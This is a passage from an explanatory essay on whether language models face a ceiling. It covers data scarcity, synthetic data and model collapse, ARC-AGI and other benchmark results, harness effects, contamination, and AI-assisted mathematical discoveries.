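Villalobos's group forecast that models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (80 per cent interval), with 2028 as the median. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, the date moves to 2027. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 estimate of the entire stock. The 70-billion-parameter version used about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. In *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI still expects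 human text to run short before 2030 but thinks other kinds of data can fill the gap.

Progress would not stop as soon as the text ran out, because developers could train larger models on the same text. In Hoffmann's formula, this would remove the loss due to too few parameters, which is about half of the avoidable loss for a compute-optimal model. Halving the avoidable loss by adding parameters and text together would take about 100 times the compute. This agrees with Villalobos and colleagues' estimate that larger models could deliver the equivalent of another 100-fold scale-up before reaching a plateau.

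### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained some 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

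D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times the original. Epoch's 300 trillion tokens already include a gain from repeated passes, so multiplying them by these factors would count that gain twice.

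The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it assumes that extra passes never do harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a token on the second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. But in about a quarter of comparable cases, a model trained repeatedly on its text ended up with a higher loss than one trained on it once. On a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Frontier models are much larger, so they may tolerate even less repetition unless their training text grows with their size.

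Better training methods can get more out of the same text. Kim's group limited its models to 200 million tokens and found that ordinary training soon overfitted, learning quirks of those tokens that did not hold elsewhere. To prevent this, the group penalised large parameter values up to 30 times as strongly as usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, and they expect the saving to persist with more text. They also tested the approach on a model that had already had some training, and it did better with 4 billion tokens of mathematical text than the standard method did with 73 billion.

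### Other media and private text

Developers can also train on material other than prose. Muennighoff's group found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text, even for models tested only on ordinary-language tasks. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, at 30 tokens per image or second of video. The Decoder reports an earlier Epoch estimate that images, video and audio could triple the available data, while *AI in 2030* says they might increase it tenfold or more.

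By the square-root rule, three times the data supports nine times the compute, which is about a year and a half of growth at the recent rate. Ten times the data would support a little over three years of growth. Both calculations assume that a model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text. Epoch AI treats this as an open question, since models in 2025 still did worse than people on fairly simple questions about pictures.

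Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using it would violate users' privacy, and Villalobos's group calculates that it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write more is hardly practical, because ten million people typing full-time would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

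### Text written by models

Models can easily write enough text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model's output may not contain anything the next model needs to learn.

Synthetic text has worked best where a program can check it. Epoch AI says DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written material and generated trillions of tokens. The trillions figure looks high, since the 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote would total only 53 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. But even 53 billion tokens would be hundreds or thousands of times the amount of human-written material.

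Training on unchecked model output is riskier. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the loss of information about the original human text when each model in a series trains on the output of the one before it. The models' output becomes more uniform and less realistic. Rare material is especially easy to lose. If a model writes 1,000 documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a certain disease, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it and the next model can't learn about it.

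*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. In a simple case, each generation estimates an average from a sample, and sampling adds one unit of error variance. If each new sample replaces the old one, the variance reaches ten units after ten generations. If developers keep all the samples, the new one makes up only 1/k of the data in generation k and adds 1/k² units. The total is then 1.55 units after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that keeping the original data is also more realistic than replacing it.

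Synthetic text can still do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves for simplified models that the damage generally persists as long as synthetic data make up a fixed share of the training data, and that it can be worse in larger models. One comparison kept the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaced a real one, which is a harder test than adding synthetic text to all the available real text. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data can prevent collapse in models that meet certain conditions, but that some models collapse severely anyway.

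Both sides mostly study models trained on the unfiltered output of earlier models. Keeping only the solutions that pass a test adds information about which outputs are right, so model collapse is a weaker objection to training on synthetic mathematics and code. It remains a serious objection in history or medicine, where a second model may have to check the answers and can share the first one's mistakes.

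### Spending compute on something else

Developers can also put more of their compute into stages that need little new text, such as reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that, judging from posts on Twitter, companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He said this stage can use a great deal of compute because a model writes very long attempts and learns relatively little from each.

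These methods have produced large gains where answers can be checked. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics contest, and taking a majority vote over several answers, which uses more inference, also raised it.

The leading companies keep their training compute private, so figures for their 2026 models are largely extrapolated. Villalobos's group cites estimates of about 5 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. If compute grew fourfold a year from the end of 2023, it would reach about 3 × 10^27 operations at the end of 2026. Using all of that for compute-optimal pretraining would require about 100 trillion tokens, a third of Epoch's estimated stock of human text. A company that uses half its compute for reinforcement learning would need less text.

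Growth in compute may also slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer and developers don't add chips faster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of that growth since 2018 to longer runs. But a run that lasts too long may be out of date when it finishes, because rivals can start later with better chips and methods.

### Does text leave out too much of the world?

LeCun argues that most human knowledge is not language, an objection that would apply even with unlimited text. He bases it partly on his estimate that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data than the largest models.

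The comparison depends on whether one counts the raw signal that reaches the brain, as LeCun does, or a compressed version, as Epoch's conversion assumes. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 58 million waking seconds in four years. At Epoch's rate of 30 tokens per second of video, that is 1.7 billion tokens, and Llama 3 trained on almost 9,000 times as many. Much of the raw signal is repetitive, since a child looks at the same rooms and faces every day, and nobody knows how much of it matters for learning.

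Sutskever gives a reason to doubt that the amount of visual data explains children's abilities. He says that when he was five and loved cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although children that age spend most of their time at home and see little variety. He thinks evolution may have supplied much of that ability.

LeCun has proposed designs that learn a world model from video by predicting an abstract description of what comes next. They leave out details, such as the exact movement of leaves, that are unpredictable and rarely matter. Such a model could well help a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, but office work may not require one. DeepSeek-R1 learned from text alone and still outperformed most human competitors on Codeforces.

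### Can models learn more from less?

Better algorithms reduce the resources needed to reach a given level of performance. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.3 to 6.3.

That range makes a large difference to Skeptic's argument. The table applies it to the 10^35-operation run for the seven years from 2023 to 2030, assuming better algorithms reduce parameters and text in equal proportion.

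| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed in 2030 | Text needed, as a multiple of Epoch's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2 × 10^34 | 860 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^32 | 77 |
| 6.3-fold | 2.5 × 10^29 | 3 |

Villalobos's group doesn't know how much of the past gain came from needing less data. If most of it came from needing less computation for the same amount of text, the shortage of text would be worse than the table suggests.

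People learn from far less language than models do, which shows how much room there is for improvement. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 180 million tokens by the age of 20. Llama 3 was trained on about 80,000 times as many, and the fivefold saving that Kim's group estimates would still leave it using about 16,000 times as many.

Sutskever regards this gap as the central problem. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could expect better results from scaling up the same recipe. He thinks the field is now returning to research, though with much bigger computers. Pretraining data are finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He thinks the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old knows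 far less than a model but understands that knowledge more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make.

One answer, from Patel's Believer, is that people don't start from nothing, because the human genome contains a compressed record of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. This isn't certain, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging space and quantity.

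Sutskever expects part of the improvement to come from value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it is finished. With a good value function, a model could learn from a dead end as soon as it recognised one, without waiting for its final score. He says this would make training more efficient, but that slower training without value functions could achieve the same results. He has other ideas about why people generalise better than models, but declined to explain them. He has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company has raised $3 billion to pursue new methods with less compute than its largest rivals.

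Believer also thinks the comparison with people is unfair to the models. Much of their training text is irrelevant material from online shops, and predicting the next token has little to do with the work people want done. Inefficient learning also matters less for a model than for a person, because a company can train a model once and then copy it. As long as developers can find or generate enough examples, poor generalisation makes training more expensive but doesn't limit what a model can learn.

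METR's time horizons kept lengthening in the year after the interview, so if the age of scaling has ended, its end did not stop progress. But developers can generate practice material for tasks like METR's, so the results are weak evidence about whether models have become better at learning from a few examples.

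## What happened to the tests that language models were expected to fail?

A fair test of learning from a few examples needs problems that nobody can practise for. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of such problems, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. For five years it was the sceptics' favourite evidence, because people found the puzzles easy and language models mostly failed them.

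### Chollet's argument

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. He distinguishes this from skill at a task, which a system can gain by practising enough or storing enough answers. ARC Prize, the non-profit he co-founded to run the tests, therefore defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

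In a 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet compared language models to databases that can interpolate between their entries. He thought their scores on most benchmarks rose with scale because memorising was enough to pass. He granted that such systems might automate many jobs, as long as the work stayed the same. When Patel asked why the best model wouldn't master ARC within a year, Chollet said only experiment could settle that, but he thought existing methods had plateaued. He would change his mind if models adapted on the fly to something absent from their training data.

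Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and one wrong cell means no credit. In one public puzzle, the first grids contain green lines on a black background, and the second grids are identical except that some black cells have turned yellow. Most people see that the rule is to colour yellow any area that green lines completely enclose.

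Solving that puzzle requires understanding the difference between inside and outside, but no schooling. Every puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private, so a model can't pass by remembering answers from the web.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best contest score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year. One of the new techniques was test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters using a puzzle's examples before answering.

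In December 2024, six months after Chollet's interview with Patel, OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 76 per cent on Chollet's ARC-AGI test. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports that o3 passed the human baseline of 85 per cent when given much more compute. ARC Prize first put the cost of the cheaper run at about $20 a puzzle. The higher-scoring run used 172 times as much compute, so at the same rate it would have cost over $3,000 a puzzle.

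OpenAI had trained o3 with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that base models without such reasoning still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. Chollet was therefore right that more pretraining would not be enough. But progress came from training a language model further, whereas he had expected it to require combining deep learning with a separate search over programs.

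ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format as those in the first version but often combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the designers chose them to resist brute-force search. People take about five minutes to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version. The Decoder reports that people solved 60 per cent on average, and that a human panel solved all of them for about $17 each. At launch, o3 scored about 4 per cent, and eWeek lists DeepSeek-R1 at 0.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 at zero.

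| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | First contest winner | about 20% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, cheaper run | 76% | about $20 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3 | about 4% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | late 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
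| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |

The late-2025 scores and costs come from ARC Prize, and the Gemini result comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Contest entries are tested on a different private set from commercial models, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Claims about ARC-AGI-2 quickly became outdated. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, contrasts scores above 90 per cent on many parts of MMLU with scores below 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and concludes that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are independent. Opus 4.5 had already passed 20 per cent when the survey appeared, and four months later Opus 5 scored well above the human average.

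### Games without instructions

For the third version, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player isn't told the controls or the goal. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things. The early levels introduce rules that later levels combine.

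The score for each completed level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the player took, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, a player who completes the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

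Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two of them had finished. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. From the official logs of the 25 public games, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent. A person who finished every level with 44 per cent more actions than the baseline would get that score. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is more informative than the 100 per cent figure, which is guaranteed by the way the games were selected.

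When the test launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent in the foundation's revised results. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that scores then rose from 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. He joked that anyone who extrapolated from this rise would expect models to master the test by the end of the year. Later in July, Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

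### Why one model scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the day Astra launched. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only its own written notes between actions. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between actions and summarise a long history (OpenAI calls this compaction).

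OpenAI had tested the effect of these features in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. With both features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

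ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning, with the cost of the whole set of 55 games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

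Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than without it at the highest.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, and this is the score to compare with other models' Standard results. The 99.9 per cent shows what a developer can get from Astra with features that OpenAI sells to everyone.

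The higher score seems more relevant to whether a language model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, because human testers also remembered their own reasoning between moves. Chollet accepts settings of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general features that are available to all customers, provided testers report them and their cost, but rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

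An experiment with researchers at Duke University shows why he draws the line there. The researchers built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent in a variant of another public game, but in yet another game the model scored zero with or without it. A score achieved with a harness like this mostly reflects how well its designers' strategy fits the game.

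Even the cheaper adapter runs cost more than people did. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $342 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished.

### What ARC Prize concludes

The ARC Prize Foundation had expected models to solve games eventually but to need far more trial and error than people. Astra, using the adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation now says that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called the result effectively human parity on the benchmark.

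The foundation still does not claim that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence that it is AGI is lacking. The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its remaining objection is that the games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, while the real world is open-ended. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

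The paper from the spring proposes a narrower limit than Chollet did in 2024. It argues that models can now automate reasoning in any field that the base model knows well and where a program can check answers exactly. It also says that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge of the field, while people can reason well about things they know little about. Astra's success is consistent with this limit, because a game has an exact test of victory and a company could train a model on thousands of similar games. At least for small, self-contained worlds, though, Astra's success counts against the paper's statement that highly efficient adaptation was still well out of reach.

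Each version of the test has also lasted less time than the one before. Models took five years to reach human scores on the first version, at most 16 months to pass 90 per cent on the second, and six months to reach human efficiency on the third.

### Research mathematics and software repair

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch declared the set saturated. OpenAI's own figure is 98 per cent.

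The two scores come from different versions of the set. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, after addressing errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model of 2025 would have scored only about 9 per cent (5/0.58) without the errors, assuming it would have solved the corrected problems as often as the rest.

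Progress on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, is harder to measure because the test conditions changed. GPT-4 scored 1.7 per cent in 2023, when it had to write each repair in one go from a few retrieved files. In 2024 SWE-agent, a harness that let a model open files and run code, raised GPT-4 Turbo to 12.5 per cent, so part of the later rise came from better tools. Developers then moved to the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, on which Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

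In February 2026 OpenAI said that this benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had test cases that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every repair except the original programmer's, a model that had not seen the original repairs could not score much above 84 per cent. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

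### The trend across many tests

A saturated benchmark can't register further progress, and a new one starts near zero, so no single benchmark shows the whole period since 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many of them. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from a large table of results. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so GPT-4 and Astra can appear on one scale although no test separates them both from their rivals.

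If a is 0.2, for example, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, a model 10 points better scores 88 per cent, and one 20 points better scores 98 per cent. The first 10 points add 38 percentage points to the raw score and the second add only 10, but both count equally in the index. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

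GPT-4 scored 125.8, o1 reached 142.3 in December 2024, and Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The first models trained to reason at length appeared a few months after this acceleration began, which fits the ARC results. Progress has been steady since then, with a gain of 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra.

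Other ways of combining tests give less consistent results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, also publishes an index. TNW reports that Astra at first scored 61 on it, the same as its predecessor, although its score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness had risen eightfold. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was then five points ahead of Astra. On the fifth version of the index, in November 2026, Fable 5.1 was eight points behind Astra, according to the standings in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59 until Fable 5.2 scored 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. The order of the leading models depends heavily on which tests the company includes, so small differences on such an index aren't very meaningful.

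Language models still score well below the maximum on some current tests. Carbon got the best score, 54, on a test of factual knowledge that is scored from −100 to 100 and penalises false answers.

### Had the models seen the tests?

ARC Prize believes that training data explain part of the rise in scores on the first two versions of its test. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote in its reasoning that the number 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

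This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get most of the benefit of seeing them without doing so. A model invents and solves similar puzzles, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a private one will probably resemble something from practice. The foundation doesn't know whether any company did this on purpose. The method clearly works, since Nvidia's team won the 2025 contest with synthetic puzzles, test-time training and a model of only 4 billion parameters. But the team scored 24 per cent, so practice with a small model still falls well short of 90 per cent.

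Contamination could explain much of the rise on the first two ARC versions and some of the rise on SWE-bench. It is a weaker explanation for ARC-AGI-3, because the private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. Contamination is also a risk for FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for much of the set and has seen many of the problems. But TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page, after several revisions, lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 83 per cent on FrontierMath, and a rival's model should not have benefited from OpenAI's access.

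### Faulty questions and favourable reruns

Most of the known faults in these tests lower the scores of capable models. A wrong answer key or a test that rejects good code marks correct work as wrong, so the higher score after a correction reflects ability the model already had. The exception is a model that has memorised the faulty answer, because it gains points from the fault.

Scoring rules can also change. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, and that the best model scored 0.37 per cent. The foundation later adopted a baseline nearer the middle of the players who finished a level, which raised the best score to 0.5 per cent, a much smaller change than the rise to 62.7 per cent.

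Companies can rerun a test under different conditions until they like the result, which the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call benchmaxxing. TNW reported that OpenAI changed five figures on Astra's launch page after publishing it. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6 per cent in a draft for the press and 99.99 on the live page. Such reruns might change which of two close rivals appears to lead, but they can't raise a score from 5 per cent to 97.

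### Training for a known kind of test

Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize attributed the result to better reasoning. It was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the test's format became public. The Decoder points out that Anthropic could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

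This objection could explain the most, because it applies even to tests that are private and free of errors. It fits Ilya Sutskever's suspicion that developers choose training tasks with the tests in mind, and it would explain why Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 did not at first show up in the Artificial Analysis index. Still, a model that has practised on many games and then works out the rules of a new one is doing more than recalling answers. How much more depends on how much the new game differs from the ones it practised on, and nobody outside the companies can measure that without knowing the training data.

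### What a score says about the method

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) summarises the view of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, that language models are a kind of "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends methods that psychologists developed for studying babies and animals, which, like language models, can't explain how they reach an answer.

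Her cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but he got them by reading small movements that his questioners made without noticing, not by calculating. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Mitchell's argument affects what anyone can predict from the scores, but not how much they rose. A model that solves a puzzle by an unintended method may fail when it can't use that method. Apple's researchers had a similar worry when they forbade models to solve their puzzles by writing programs.

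Recordings of Astra's games show that it kept notes, in a compact notation of its own, on where objects were, which click moved what, and what it planned to do next. In a harness where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This looks like working out the rules of a game, and it is hard to see what cue could have given away the answers, as the questioner's cues did for the horse. But the notes show only part of what the model does. In the harness where it scored 99.9 per cent, OpenAI's system carries the model's private reasoning from move to move, and ARC Prize can't read it.

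## Have language models found out anything that people did not know?

Someone already knows the rules of the games in ARC-AGI-3 and the answers to the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. A model that passes these tests can solve problems it hasn't seen, but the most direct test of the ceiling argument is whether a model has discovered something that nobody knew.

A language model's discovery must be new and correct, and the model must have made the decisive contribution. One early claim failed because the results weren't new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues those problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about.

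### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to improve computer programs by trial and selection. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the process resembles natural selection. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores proposed solutions. The system then repeats four steps:

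1. It puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt.
2. A language model writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator scores each new version.
4. The best correct versions join the pool for the next round.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system tries to keep the pool varied. The language model can be wrong most of the time, because the evaluator discards its failures.

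AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice, first to blocks and then within them, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Its method can also be applied to blocks of larger matrices, so the saving grows with size. Multiplying 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 per cent fewer. Anyone can check the method by expanding its formulas.

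DeepMind presented this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. Critics pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and Abraham Waksman one with 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

where the x's come from a row of one matrix and the y's from a column of the other. The product x₁x₂ serves a whole row of the answer and y₁y₂ a whole column, so the total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. But the identity assumes that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂. This holds for numbers but not for matrices, so the older methods don't work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's method is therefore new for block multiplication, but it isn't the most economical way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers.

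No person supplied the new method, but people did much of the work that made the search possible. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions.

### Open problems with the failures counted

By August 2026 language models were also producing proofs. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company published ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of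 a proof.

These announcements didn't report how many attempts failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI admitted failing on other major problems but didn't say how many, what the total cost was or how much human guidance was involved. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, made similar objections in a lecture that summer. He added that a model may have seen much of a solution in its training data.

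*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test designed to meet these objections. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300, 72 hours and no human help, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

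A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. If every attempt used its full budget, the average cost per solution, including failed attempts, would be about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and its total rose to five.

| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
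|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can't be much denser than the powers of two | False | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours even if it is extremely close to needing two | False | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers involve many more than log n primes | True | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | True | 1 of 3 | $363 |
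| 571 | For every fraction from 1 up to 2, some two-colourable pattern has that growth exponent | True | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost more than $220,000. For 56 of the remaining problems, 172 attempts produced nothing.

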